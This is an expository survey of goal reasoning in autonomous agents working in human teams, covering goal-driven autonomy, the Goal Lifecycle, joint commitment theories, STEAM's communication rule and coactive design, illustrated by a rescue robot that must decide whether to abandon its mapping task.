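# Goal reasoning in teams of humans and autonomous agents: shared goals, refusal, trust and the justification of goal changes

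## What is goal reasoning, and what changes when the agent has teammates?

Goal reasoning is an artificial agent's deliberation about which goals to pursue. Most AI planning systems take a goal from a person and search for actions that will achieve it. As it works, a goal reasoning agent can also drop that goal, suspend it, rank it below another, or replace it with one that nobody gave it. Researchers have built such agents to control underwater vehicles, simulated fighter aircraft, simulated disaster-relief teams and the units in strategy games.

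When an agent works alone, the main question about a change of goal is whether the agent chose well. In a team with people, we also need to know what a shared goal commits each member to, when the agent may refuse a goal from a teammate, how its goal changes affect people's trust, and how it should justify them.

Researchers had long studied goal reasoning under other names when, according to the editorial of a *Special issue on goal reasoning*, a series of workshops began in 2010. In *Goal Reasoning*, the preface to one workshop's papers, Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila (2013) distinguished the field from work in which designers tell an agent what to achieve, and acknowledged that no mature application existed. Five years later, in *Goal Reasoning*, Aha (2018) still counted only a few mature applications.

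### Goals and plans

A goal is a condition that an agent is trying to bring about or maintain. A plan is the sequence of actions meant to achieve it. *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics* (Roberts, Vattam and colleagues, 2014) formalizes this distinction. Let S be the set of all world states, each one a set of facts, and let g be the facts the agent wants to be true. The states that achieve the goal are S_g = {s ∈ S | g ⊆ s}, or every state that contains those facts. Many plans can lead from the starting state to a state in S_g, so an agent can discard its plan and keep its goal.

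Roberts and colleagues distinguish replanning, which changes the plan but keeps the goal, from "regoaling", which changes the goal. An underwater vehicle that drifts off course in a current and takes a new heading to the same waypoint has replanned. If a ship approaches while the vehicle is measuring salinity, a motion planner will avoid a collision and continue the measurements. But it can't decide whether the vehicle should stop measuring and adopt a new goal, such as hiding or going home to report the ship.

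In a driving simulation that Bobrow, Brinn, Burstein and Laddaga described in the 2013 workshop papers, a car meets ice in a turn. With goal reasoning switched off, the controller turns the wheel further to try to get back to its planned course, and the car hits the building on the far corner. With goal reasoning on, the controller suspends the goal of following the route and gives priority to its background safety goals. It steers in the direction the car is moving and brakes until the tyres grip. It then resumes the route goal and plans a new route, because the car has missed the turn.

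*The Problem with Problems* (Cox, 2020) uses separate functions for choosing goals and planning. An interpretation function β takes the current state and a goal, which may be empty, and returns a goal (β(s, g) → g′). A planning function φ takes a state, a goal and any existing plan, and returns a plan, but it cannot change the goal.

Goals come in layers. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) places a mission above an agent's goals, which the agent can add to or modify while the mission stays the same. So two people may disagree about whether an agent has "changed its goal" merely because one means the task and the other means the purpose behind it. The same work separates transient goals, such as a car's destination, from invariant goals, such as the safety constraints the car must respect throughout the drive, whatever the destination.

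Not every agent needs goal reasoning. Aha identifies two conditions that call for it. The human operator is sometimes unavailable to choose the agent's goals, and nobody can write down in advance a complete function from situations to goals. If such a function existed, the agent could just look up its goal. Addison's *La VIDA* (2025) considers an extreme case, in which the agent's goals have become invalid and it has little guidance about what to pursue instead. Addison proposes a motivation system that both drives and constrains the choice of new goals.

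### Goal-driven autonomy, step by step

The simplest widely used model is goal-driven autonomy, which Molineaux, Klenk and Aha introduced in 2010. Its planner produces a plan ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ and a matching list of expectations ⟨χ₁, …, χₙ⟩ for the state of the world after each action. The agent then goes through four steps as it acts.

Suppose a supervisor sends a rescue robot to map the east wing of a damaged building. On the way, the robot's microphones pick up someone calling from the west wing.

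Discrepancy detection comes first. After each action aᵢ, the agent compares what it observes with χᵢ. The robot's plan predicted empty, silent corridors, so the voice is a discrepancy. If the expectations had covered only walls and floors, the detector would have missed the voice, because it responds only to departures from those expectations. Expectations that are too exact cause false alarms, so the underwater agent that Aha describes predicts ranges of values. Some recent systems also look ahead. *R-HTN*, a 2026 planning system, uses "discrepancy" for a conflict with the agent's standing rules and tests for conflicts that the plan will run into within its next n actions. One of its agent types then changes only the plan, repairing it to avoid the conflict and still achieve the user's goal.

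Next the agent generates an explanation, a hypothesis about what caused the discrepancy. The voice might belong to a trapped survivor or a member of another rescue crew, or it might be a radio that someone left on or an echo from the east wing itself. This step matters because each hypothesis calls for a different response, and if the voice is an echo, the agent should carry on as before.

Goal formulation turns the explanation into one or more candidate goals. If the robot decides that the explanation is a survivor, it might propose the goal "locate the caller in the west wing". In early agents, a designer wrote rules that specified which goal to propose for a given explanation, and with what priority.

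The last step is goal management. The robot now has two pending goals, the map and the caller, and must choose what to give the planner. It could keep mapping, suspend the map and go west, or abandon the map. The underwater agent picks the goal with the highest priority number. Roberts and colleagues describe another agent, M-ARTUE, which scores each goal on how well it would serve three needs (social, exploratory and opportunistic) and weights each score by how urgent the need is at the time. In a preliminary study, M-ARTUE performed as well as an agent with hand-written knowledge of the test domain.

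Aha's group ran the four steps on a real underwater vehicle in Chesapeake Bay. The vehicle had to survey an area while a simulated surface vessel crossed it. When the vehicle detected only engine noise, it registered a discrepancy but did not adopt a new goal. When it detected active sonar pings, it explained them as a sign of a hostile vessel, retreated to a safe point, and resumed the survey once the pings stopped. It responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and all six trials in the water. The researchers had defined retreat as the right response to pings, so the trials tested whether the loop works on a small vehicle's computer. They did not include a choice like the rescue robot's, where two goals compete and nobody has ranked them.

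### The Goal Lifecycle

The goal-driven autonomy model covers little of what happens to a goal between its selection and its end. Aha notes that it leaves out the constraints on a goal, the relation between a goal and the tasks that achieve it, and any process for suspending or revising a goal whose plan has failed. The Goal Lifecycle, which Roberts and colleagues set out in 2014, fills these gaps by treating each goal as an object that passes through stages.

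Formulating a goal means creating it with its initial constraints, and selecting it means intending to pursue it. Expanding the goal generates one or more ways to achieve it, usually plans, each with its own expectations. Committing picks one of these. Dispatching sends the chosen plan for execution, and the agent then monitors progress. For example, the rescue robot's goal "map the east wing" starts with the supervisor's deadline as a constraint. The robot expands the goal into a route through the lobby and a route through the loading bay, commits to the lobby route, and dispatches it.

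When something notable happens, the agent evaluates its effect on the goal. It can then continue as before, repair the plan, or expand the goal again, all without changing the goal itself. It can also defer the goal until later, drop it, or replace it with a new one. A blocked lobby calls for repairing the plan, while the voice from the west wing makes deferring the goal a possibility.

GRIM, a system from Aha's group, shows how an agent might use a single number to choose among these options. It directs two vehicles in a simulated disaster-relief operation that must survey an airport and two office buildings. GRIM measures the uncertainty left in each survey as the length of search pattern the vehicles have yet to cover. It plots how that length is expected to fall over time, along with the slowest acceptable fall. When progress is about to cross the slower line, GRIM evaluates the goal,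 then marks it as finished, drops it as failed, or adjusts the goal or its plan. In simulation, GRIM completed more goals under changing conditions when it used the adjusting strategies.

The larger gain over goal-driven autonomy is that the system records more about each goal. Each goal has a node, ⟨C, X, x, o⟩, which holds its constraints C, the possible plans X, the chosen plan x and the current stage o. Aha's later version also stores the plan's expectations and any discrepancies associated with the goal. Goal-driven autonomy, as specified, keeps a set of pending goals and the active one. So after the robot has turned west, a Lifecycle node can still show that the map is deferred and not abandoned, which route the robot was following, and that a voice interrupted it. Robot architectures outside this line of work keep similar records. The goal manager in *Can you do this?* (2020), for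 example, gives every goal a status, such as active, suspended or failed, and keeps rejected goals for later inspection. An agent can use such records in any justification it has to give.

Two details of the 2014 model matter for teams. First, Roberts and colleagues separate the constraints that came with a goal, for instance from a human operator, from those the agent added later. The supervisor's deadline is a given constraint, while the robot added its own preference for dry floors. An agent that keeps track of this difference can at least tell which constraints it has no right to relax. Second, they give each goal an "inertia", a bias against changing its stage. Inertia depends on how far along the goal is, how many plans the agent has for it, how long ago it last changed stage, how often it has done so, and the resources committed to it. These factors don't include other people's work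 that depends on the goal.

### What teammates add

Suppose the robot turns west and sends no message. An engineer is waiting for the map before she clears the east wing for medics, who have already unpacked on that side of the building. Their plans rest on expectations too, including that a map would arrive. To them, the robot's change of goal is itself a discrepancy, and they have to explain it with less information than the robot had. It may have broken down, lost its way or found a fire. The change was easy for the robot but disrupts everyone else's work. Theories of joint commitment, the commitment a team holds to a shared goal, are meant to manage this disruption.

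Knowledge is also divided. The supervisor hasn't heard the voice that the robot heard, but may know that another crew entered the west wing ten minutes ago, which would explain it. Neither of them can rank the two goals well alone. In goal-driven autonomy, the explanation step uses the agent's own observations and models. It includes what a teammate knows only if someone sends that information or the designer has given the agent a way to infer it. The operator may also lack information that the agent has, which Aha names as one reason an agent might object to a command.

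Teammates also change where goals come from. A lone agent has its initial goals and any it formulates for itself, while a team member also receives goals from others, with different degrees of authority. In *Hybrid Goal Selection and Planning in a Goal Reasoning Agent*, Floyd, Roberts and Aha represent authority by labelling goals hard or soft. A valid plan must achieve every hard goal, but it includes a soft goal only if that goal is worth its cost. Goals from the supervisor are hard unless the supervisor says otherwise, and goals that the agent proposes to itself are, in practice, soft. The designers have thus ranked the supervisor's goals above the agent's own by default. The rescue robot may add the caller to its plan as a detour, but it may not give up the map.

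The right label depends on the agent's role. Floyd and colleagues distinguish three cases: an agent that leads the team gives more weight to its own preferences, an agent under a single leader gives more weight to the leader's, and an agent among peers may weigh everyone's equally. For the supervised case, they score a goal's expected effect on each of several factors, such as time, safety and humanitarian assistance, as −1, 0 or +1. They then multiply each score by the weight the supervisor gives that factor and add the results to get the goal's utility.

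An example with invented numbers, which extends the sum to the other roles, shows how the robot's role can change its response to the same caller in the same building. Finding the caller takes time (−1) and helps someone in distress (+1). The supervisor weights time at 0.8 and humanitarian assistance at 0.5, while the robot's own weights are 0.3 and 0.8. As a subordinate, the robot uses the supervisor's weights, computes 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 and ignores the caller. As leader, it uses its own weights, computes 0.8 − 0.3 = +0.5 and goes. As a peer, it averages the two results, gets +0.1 and narrowly decides to go.

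The subordinate's answer also looks wrong. The supervisor probably weighted time so heavily because she believed the building was empty. Her numbers depend on what she knew when she gave them as much as on what she cares about, so a robot that applies them faithfully after the facts have changed may do something she would never have asked for.

Real teams mix these roles. A robot may be a subordinate of the incident commander, a peer of a second robot, and the supervisor of a small drone it sends through a window. Software agents already fill the supervising role. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) describes orchestrator agents, which receive a high-level objective from outside and assign sub-goals to specialised agents.

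Aha's group has tested one mixed team with real people in it. Their Tactical Battle Manager flies simulated aircraft as wingmen to a human pilot in combat beyond visual range. It changes its goal when the pilot commands it to, when it expects its current goal to fail, or when it spots a better target. For some discrepancies, it first looks for a new plan and keeps its goal if it finds one. In 200 simulated battles with no human pilot, it beat an expert-written agent 165 times and lost five times. Fighter pilots then flew in the simulator with one to three of these wingmen each. They reported a lighter workload and generally viewed the system favourably. They rated its usability and its effect on the mission, so we can learn little from their answers about how it felt when a wingman changed its goal during a fight.

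Goal reasoning agents built for an underwater survey, an air battle and a strategy game are hard to compare, and results from one are of little use in judging another. In *Human-Agent Teaming as a Common Problem for Goal Reasoning*, Molineaux, Floyd and colleagues (2018) proposed teamwork with people as a problem that the whole field could share. Floyd and colleagues adopt one team structure from that work, the Single Supervisor model, in which one agent takes goals from one human supervisor and can also formulate its own.

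Their experiments on "human-agent teaming" use a simulated supervisor instead of a human, and the program draws the supervisor's preferences at random. The supervisor communicates with the agent only at the start of the mission and at the debriefing. This set-up can measure how well an agent serves preferences it only partly knows, but it prevents the rescue robot from calling the supervisor to ask, which would be the most obvious thing to do.

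### Is goal reasoning only planning?

Some planning researchers doubt that goal reasoning is a separate subject from planning. *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning* (Paredes and Ruml, 2017) re-examines the evidence for goal-driven autonomy. In a strategy game, an agent with a goal reasoner had done better than one that planned once and one that kept replanning towards its first goal. Paredes and Ruml suspected that the rival planners were too weak. A planner that could reason about what it had not yet seen might do the same things without a goal reasoner.

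They built a small grid game, Harvester World, to reproduce the original scenarios. A harvester earns 50 points for each load of food it brings to base, and loses 1 point for every move and 10 when it shares a cell with an enemy. Their planner uses hindsight optimization. It generates a set of complete imaginary worlds by randomly choosing values for whatever is uncertain, such as where food or enemies might be. It solves each world by ordinary search, averages the results for each possible next move, and makes the move with the best average. Then it observes the world again and repeats the process.

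The resulting behaviour looks much like goal reasoning. On its way to food at position 7, the harvester found food at position 4 and took that home instead. In another run it set off for food in one corner, found it walled off by obstacles, and went after the food on the other side. The walled-off food no longer added to the expected score, so the harvester changed course without any component deciding to drop a goal. For larger problems, Paredes and Ruml suggest stacking planners, so that an action of the upper planner, such as "rescue survivors", becomes a goal for the lower one. On this view the rescue robot needs no goal manager, because an upper planner that values both maps and survivors would change the goal when the robot heard the voice.

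The experiments provide limited evidence. Two of the three scenarios use only one instance each and the third uses ten, the planner knew the enemy's policy in advance, and no goal reasoning agent played Harvester World for comparison. Paredes and Ruml's claims are correspondingly modest. They agree that such problems call for goal reasoning and deny only that it needs a separate module. They describe the stacked planners as speculation.

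In that narrow form, the objection is a good one, and goal reasoning researchers have in effect conceded part of it. Floyd and colleagues merged goal selection with planning because an agent that picks its goals first may find out too late that it cannot achieve them together. Conversely, Roberts and colleagues show that ordinary replanning, and planning that picks a worthwhile subset of goals, are special cases of their Lifecycle. Since each theory can include the other, the disagreement is probably about how to divide an agent's reasoning into components.

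A more substantial reply, drawing on Cox, is that a classical planner has no representation of what was wrong with its starting state. It receives only that state, a goal and a model of actions. Given the goal of putting block D on block A, it will do so, and will do so again if the world changes, without representing D as a roof that keeps the rain out. Cox wants an agent to return a new goal, a plan for it, and an explanation that justifies the goal by linking it to the situation. Stacked planners can partly meet this requirement, since the upper planner's plan provides the reason for the lower planner's goal, but at the top of the stack there is only a reward function. In Harvester World, for example, a load of food offsets five meetings with an enemy because Paredes and Ruml set the values at 50 and 10.

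That is harmless for a harvester alone on a grid. For the rescue robot, someone would have to decide before the mission how many metres of mapped corridor equal one unidentified voice. If the supervisor later asked why the east wing has no map, the explanation would be that ratio, which she may never have agreed to. Whether a goal manager or a planner's expected score caused the switch, the engineer is still waiting and the robot has stopped doing what the supervisor sent it to do.

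## What does sharing a goal commit teammates to?

Two people can want the same thing without being committed to it together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which people scattered around a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. They take care not to collide, but they aren't doing anything together. Members of a dance company who made the same movements as part of a performance would be acting together. A dancer who left partway through would let the others down, whereas someone in the park could stop running without affecting anyone else.

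The engineer, the medics and the rescue robot all have the same goal, which is to get a map of the east wing. Philosophers disagree about what else must be true between them for the robot to let the others down by turning west.

### Gilbert and Bratman

Margaret Gilbert (2009) argues in *Shared intention and personal intentions* that people share an intention when they are "jointly committed to intend as a body" to do something. In her best-known example, Jack and Sue are out walking together, and Jack goes so fast that Sue can't keep up. Sue, unlike a stranger on the same pavement, is entitled to rebuke him. Gilbert infers that Jack owes it to Sue to keep to a pace she can match.

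A joint commitment starts only when everyone has expressed readiness for it, and no single party can rescind it, whereas a person can make or drop a personal decision alone. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) holds that anyone who wants to leave a joint commitment early needs the others' concurrence. The parties need not have made an agreement. In one of her cases, Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together, and they share an intention once they have exchanged pleased glances and started planning. A supervisor who assigns one goal to an engineer and a robot might create a joint commitment in much the same way.

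On this view, the robot cannot release itself from its commitment to the map, however good its reason. Many philosophers find that too strong. Abraham Roth has suggested a weaker condition, under which each participant may revise the shared intention alone when circumstances change, and the others must go along unless they think there has been a mistake. This suits an agent that often has information its teammates lack. But the teammates can look for a mistake only if they know the agent has revised the intention.

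In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Michael Bratman builds shared intention out of ordinary individual intentions. In his example, two people are travelling to Boston. Each intends that they both make the trip, and intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other person into the boot of the car. Each also intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way. Each person's intention will last, other things equal, if and only if the other's does. All of this is more or less in the open. Bratman offers these conditions as sufficient for acting together and leaves open whether they are necessary.

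On Bratman's account, two people who share an intention to travel together need not owe each other anything. A traveller who intends the joint trip and knowingly fails to board the plane is irrational, because her actions don't fit her own intention. She has also wronged her companion if she made a promise or encouraged the companion to rely on her, but that follows from a separate moral norm. Bratman imagines a string quartet of Ayn Rand enthusiasts who can play together even though they all insist that they have no obligations to one another.

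Gilbert and Bratman were writing about people, but their dispute bears on how to build a robot, even if the designer leaves open whether a robot can owe anyone anything. A designer who follows Gilbert would make the robot get its teammates' agreement before it abandons the map. One who follows Bratman would make it keep its plans compatible with the engineer's for as long as it intends the joint task. That requirement ends when the robot stops intending the task, so the designer would have to add a separate rule requiring it to tell her.

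### The joint persistent goal

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, made such a duty part of the definition of a shared goal. Their example is a two-car convoy in which A leads B until B knows the way home. Suppose each driver intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up the intention, and he is then free to speed away. B is likewise free to pull over if he recognises a street and thinks he knows the way.

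The convoy is fragile even if neither of these things happens. When A makes a turn, B may conclude that A is lost and make other plans. When B stops with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way. Even if A would stop for him, B may not know that, and so may be afraid to pull over.

Levesque and colleagues first define commitment for one agent. An agent has a persistent goal p, held for a reason q, if it believes that p is false, wants p to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q no longer holds. They call this commitment fanatical.

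Replacing belief with mutual belief is not enough to extend the definition to a pair. Two agents mutually believe something when each believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. If A alone discovers that the goal p is impossible, he must drop it, but the extended definition requires the pair to keep it until they mutually believe it is impossible. Letting the goal lapse as soon as mutual belief lapses also fails, because any doubt about a teammate would then dissolve the team.

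Their solution is a weaker attitude, which later work calls the weak achievement goal. Write BEL for belief, GOAL for wanting, MB for mutual belief, ◇ for "eventually" and □ for "from now on". Member x holds p as a weak goal towards y when one of three things is true:

- ¬BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p)
- BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, p))
- BEL(x, □¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, □¬p))

x either is still pursuing the goal or has privately concluded that it is achieved or impossible and is trying to make that conclusion mutually believed. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* also includes the case in which x concludes that the goal has become irrelevant because q is false.

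Two members then have a joint persistent goal p, relative to q, when three conditions hold:

1. They mutually believe that p is currently false.
2. They mutually believe that each wants p to become true eventually.
3. Until they mutually believe that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false, they mutually believe that each holds p as a weak goal.

Levesque and colleagues prove that each member of such a pair is also individually committed to p. They also prove that a member who privately concludes that the goal is achieved or impossible acquires a new persistent goal of making this mutually believed. Strictly, the joint commitment has ended by then because one member has stopped pursuing p, but the duty to notify the other member remains.

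Even if one member suspects that her teammate has given up, she has to keep working until her teammate confirms it. Levesque and colleagues think this is rational because she can count on her teammate to tell her if she is wasting her time. If teammates quit at the first suspicion, joint projects would not last long.

### What the robot owes before it turns west

Suppose a team shares the goal of getting the engineer a map of the east wing by the deadline, because the medics need that wing. The team's robot then hears a voice from the west. The voice doesn't show that the map is finished or impossible, or that the medics no longer need the wing. So the robot is still committed to the map, and telling its teammates that it is going west would not release it. The duty to notify them covers discoveries about the goal, and doesn't allow the robot to drop the goal because it has changed its mind.

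The robot can take the detour if it leaves enough time to finish the map, since the robot is then only changing the order of its work. If the detour doesn't leave enough time, the robot would be making the shared goal impossible, which team members who jointly intend an action will not do on purpose.

This is awkward for goal reasoning, because the robot drops the map to do something more important. Levesque and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a better account would let priorities change over time and let an agent drop a goal that conflicts with a higher-priority one. Teams can partly achieve this by writing the priority into q, as in "the medics need the east wing, and nobody elsewhere in the building needs help sooner". If the voice belongs to a survivor, q is now false. The robot may then stop mapping, but it must tell its teammates that somebody needs help sooner, not just that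 it has stopped. This doesn't settle what else it should say to justify the change.

A message also lets the others correct the robot. The supervisor may reply that the voice belongs to another rescue crew, in which case q was true all along. The formal theory does not allow for this correction, because Levesque and colleagues assume for simplicity that an agent that concludes a goal is unachievable never changes its mind.

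The definition also sets no time limit. The weak goal is to reach mutual belief *eventually*, so a robot that turned west now and told the engineer tomorrow would satisfy it. For the message to be useful to her, a designer has to add a deadline, most naturally before the robot turns.

Now suppose the radio is down. Levesque and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that members can always reach the right mutual belief. Taken at face value, their theory implies that the robot keeps trying to get its message through. It could resend the message, drive back to the last place where the radio worked, or send the drone out with a note. Until the message arrives, the engineer remains committed and keeps waiting.

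They suggest avoiding this by putting a time limit into q. The team might agree that if no map has arrived by 14:30, the commitment is over. The engineer and the robot can both read a clock, so they can reach the same conclusion without communicating. The engineer still loses the time until 14:30, but the medics don't wait all afternoon for the robot.

### SharedPlans

A joint persistent goal commits the members to a result but leaves the means open. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) also describes commitments to the means. In its main example, Kate and Dan are making dinner. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagne, and they will make dessert together.

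To have a SharedPlan for dinner, Kate and Dan must mutually believe that a certain set of actions, called a recipe, would produce it. Each must intend that the dinner get made and that the other succeed at their part. Each part also needs its own plan, individual or shared. Any of this can be incomplete. Kate may have decided to make mushroom puffs without choosing how, and Dan doesn't need to know how she will make them.

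Intending that a teammate succeed is an attitude towards someone else's action, and it explains much of the helpful behaviour in the theory. If Dan notices that he and Kate will need the same pan at the same time, his intention that she succeed leads him to look for ways to prevent the clash, which usually means telling her.

The same reasoning applies to changes of plan, which a joint persistent goal leaves to the individual. If the robot goes through the loading bay instead of the lobby, it is still pursuing the same goal, and the engineer doesn't need to know. But if the medics have stacked their stretchers in the loading bay, a robot that intends that they succeed has a reason to warn them.

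Grosz and Kraus disagree with Levesque and colleagues about the duty to notify, calling it "strong and rigid". If Dan burns the lasagne but still intends that dinner get made, he will tell Kate as long as he believes that telling her will help. If he gives up on the whole dinner, he no longer has that intention, and whether he tells her depends on what else he wants, such as for her to cook with him again. "Some people communicate in such situations; others do not", they write, and designers can build agents of either kind.

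This probably describes people more accurately, but for a rescue robot it relaxes the duty in the wrong case. A robot that has only deferred the map still intends that the team get one, so it will tell the engineer about the delay. But if it has abandoned the map, it may not tell her, even though she is the person who most needs to know.

### STEAM and the price of a message

Tambe's group ran into these problems in military simulations. The group had first coordinated its software helicopter pilots with hand-written rules for each situation. In exercises in 1995 and 1996, a commander broke off an engagement and flew home, leaving its company at the battle position. Another company waited indefinitely for a report from a scout that had crashed into a hillside.

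STEAM, the system Tambe described in 1997, replaced those rules with a general model of teamwork based on joint persistent goals. A leader broadcasts a request to start a team activity, and the activity begins once every member has confirmed. In the underlying theory, a single refusal prevents the joint commitment. STEAM does not support negotiation, so in practice a subordinate that disagrees conforms to the leader's choice.

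Each pilot keeps its own copy of a "team state", a record of what the team mutually believes, and can end a team activity only by updating that record. A pilot that spots an enemy tank on the route therefore broadcasts that the team must abandon the flight plan, rather than evading the tank alone. It also sends the tank's position, which the others need to choose their own way around.

If pilots broadcast every such fact, they would swamp the radio, and in hostile territory each message is a risk. Tambe therefore made each one pass a test. Suppose a pilot knows that a team activity is over. Let B be the team's benefit from ending it in a coordinated way, C_c the cost of a message, and C_mt the cost of miscoordination if some members don't know. Let τ be the probability that they don't already know. Sending the message is worth B − C_c, and silence is worth B − τ·C_mt on average. So the pilot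 communicates if and only if

τ · C_mt > C_c

STEAM used only low, medium and high for these values, so the numbers in this example are invented. A message takes up 2 minutes of other people's time, and the team loses 50 minutes if the medics go on preparing for a map that isn't coming. The robot is 90% sure that nobody knows it has stopped mapping, so the expected loss from staying silent is 0.9 × 50 = 45 minutes. That is more than 2, so it sends the message. If the engineer were following the robot's goals on a screen, τ might be 0.03. The expected loss would then be 1.5 minutes, and the robot would stay silent.

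The robot may also be unsure whether the activity is over at all, because the voice could be an echo. Tambe adds δ, the probability that the event really does end the activity, and C_n, the nuisance of a false alarm. The rule becomes

δ · τ · C_mt > C_c + (1 − δ) · C_n

With δ at 0.3 and a penalty of 20 for a false alarm, the left side (staying silent) is 13.5 and the right side (announcing) is 16, so the robot should not announce that it has stopped mapping. STEAM also allows a warning that the activity is under threat. A warning causes no false alarm but gives the team less information. If the penalty for that missing information is 5, the total for the warning is 7, lower than for either alternative. So the robot should radio that it has heard a voice and may have to stop mapping.

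Tambe tested the rule by comparing three teams of software pilots. Balanced pilots followed the rule, cautious ones always communicated, and reckless ones communicated only when the penalty for miscoordination was high. Teams of four flew an attack mission under six sets of conditions, which varied in factors such as visibility and the penalty for sending a message. The balanced and cautious teams completed the mission under all six, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The balanced team sent fewer messages when the penalty for sending them rose and more when visibility was poor. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position even under normal conditions because one needed message was never sent.

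In a second mission, escorting transport helicopters, the reckless team at first succeeded with only one or two messages. When Tambe changed the scenario so that the transports arrived late, the reckless team failed and the balanced team coped. The rule greatly reduced communication without losing missions. But every member of these teams was a program, and the designers supplied the costs. STEAM also estimated τ partly by assuming that teammates in the same place can perceive the same things. That assumption is reasonable for identical software pilots, but a poor one for a robot with sensitive microphones standing next to a person in a helmet.

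The rule also changes the nature of the duty. Tambe argues that it is consistent with joint intentions, because the theory requires a commitment to mutual belief, not a message. But a pilot that keeps quiet because a message isn't worth sending accepts some chance that its teammates don't know. On Gilbert's account, Sue's claim on Jack doesn't depend on how much time she will lose if he leaves, whereas under STEAM's rule a teammate may never hear that the robot has gone if the designer put a low value on that teammate's time.

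### Unreliable channels and vague goals

The printed rule assumes that messages always arrive. If a message gets through only with probability r, the rule becomes r · τ · C_mt > C_c. Even if the radio works only one time in ten, the robot's message is still worth sending, because r · τ · C_mt is 0.1 × 45 = 4.5 and C_c is only 2. A decision rule can therefore account for an unreliable radio, but mutual belief is harder to establish when messages may be lost.

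Suppose the robot radios that it is going west and the engineer hears it. The robot doesn't know that she heard, so she acknowledges. Now she doesn't know whether her acknowledgement arrived, so the robot acknowledges that, and so on. However many messages they exchange, whoever sent the last one can't be sure it got through. Tambe cites work by Halpern and Moses on this problem, calls it "notoriously difficult", and leaves it for future research. In STEAM, the leader repeats its request if it hears no reply within a time limit.

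The regress rules out only certainty at every level. The robot and the engineer can form all the required beliefs by assuming that messages arrive, but some of those beliefs may then be false. A workable standard for most teams is probably to acknowledge each change of goal once and to agree on a default, like the 14:30 expiry, in case no acknowledgement arrives.

Teammates can understand a vague goal differently even when they communicate perfectly. The formal definition treats the goal p as a statement that is either true or false, but people often start with something less precise. Bratman points out that human plans are typically partial, because we can't foresee the details and couldn't work them all out if we did. If the supervisor says "map the east wing" and nobody mentions the basement, the robot may conclude that it has finished and report this. The engineer will believe the report,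 and the two will mutually believe that the goal is achieved while meaning different things by it.

Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik (2022), in *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming*, list mismatches of this kind in a hypothetical air-defence team of one operator and one agent. In one case, the operator makes a rule about "fast-moving threats", a category the agent has no definition for. In another, the team should ignore aircraft that aren't heading towards friendly forces under new tactics, but the agent keeps identifying them under the old doctrine. Wray and colleagues judge that the worst problems arise because the team starts with too few shared assumptions and because people and machines perceive situations differently. They base that ranking on their own experience, consultation with other specialists and procurement documents, so it is informed opinion rather than a measurement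 of how often teams fail this way.

They propose that the agent keep three models: one of its own beliefs, one of its teammate's probable beliefs, and one of the beliefs they share. It could then notice that "fast-moving" appears in the shared model without an agreed meaning, and ask her what she means. For the second model, the agent must infer a teammate's beliefs and goals from what she says and does, which is a research problem in its own right.

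### Designing for interdependence

The logical theories start from a shared goal and derive what members must tell each other, whereas coactive design starts from the work and looks for the points where one party depends on another. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argue that most earlier research on people and robots concentrated on autonomy, meaning what a machine can do alone and what people will let it do alone. They want designers to work out the dependencies first and then shape the agent's abilities to fit them.

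At a minimum, they require an agent to be aware of the interdependence in the joint activity, take it into account in its decisions, and have the capabilities to support it. Those capabilities must include both giving and receiving support. If the engineer needs to know the robot's status, the robot must be able to report it, and if she is to help it navigate, its navigation software must accept outside guidance. A robot with excellent goal reasoning but no way to report a deferred goal would fail the capability requirement.

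Later versions of the method put the dependencies into a table. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) rate each team member on each function with a four-colour scale. As performer, a member may be able to do all of the job without help (green), all of it but not with full reliability (yellow), only parts of it without support (orange), or none of it (red). A parallel scale shows whether a member's support would improve efficiency, improve reliability, be essential, or be unavailable. In the rescue example, the row for clearing the east wing would mark the robot's support as essential to the engineer. A designer who filled in that row would know whom the robot has to tell and have a basis for setting C_mt.

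Baber and colleagues apply the scale to four software agents in a simulated maze. The team's goal is for every agent to get out by the shortest route, but one agent also collects tokens, which are traps for the others. They consider three reasons a teammate might put its own goals ahead of the team's. Its designers may have built it to do so, or they may have defined its goals by what it can do, without considering the wider constraints. Or the team's goals may conflict with something nobody predicted, as when the rescue robot hears the voice. They suggest treating the allocation of functions as a "contract" between the agent that performs a function and the agents its performance affects. Under such a contract, the robot would answer to the medics as well as to the supervisor who gave it the goal. The maze had no people in it, and the researchers assigned the capability scores themselves.

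Another response is to show everyone the goals on a shared display. *Navigating Team Cognition* (Carraway, Chang and colleagues, 2023) proposes one called Goal Terrain. It would show each goal with its sub-goals, priorities, resources and deadlines, and the dependencies between goals. It would also highlight departures from the plan, estimate their effect on the chance of success, and offer alternatives.

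In an example from Carraway and colleagues, one soldier, two ground robots and a drone must clear a suspicious package from a road before a convoy arrives. The drone can watch for enemy fighters or search for a remote detonator, but not both. If the team finds several packages instead of one, the proposed display would show how this affects the convoy's timing and suggest calling in more resources or slowing or diverting the convoy. Carraway and colleagues present a rough concept drawing of the display and leave building and testing it to future work.

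A display like this would lower STEAM's τ. If the engineer can see that the robot has deferred the map, the robot has less need to tell her. But the robot would have to know that she had looked, and Carraway and colleagues warn that people miss information when they get too much of it or get it at the wrong moment. The display also needs a working connection. With the radio down, the engineer's screen would still list the east wing as the robot's current goal.

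## How does an agent work out which goals its teammates want?

The rescue robot's teammates change their goals too. Suppose the medics unpacked near the east wing but are now repacking their equipment. They may have heard that the floor is unsafe or that casualties are arriving at another entrance, or they may just want a better spot. Nobody has told the robot why. If the medics no longer need the east wing, the map is much less useful.

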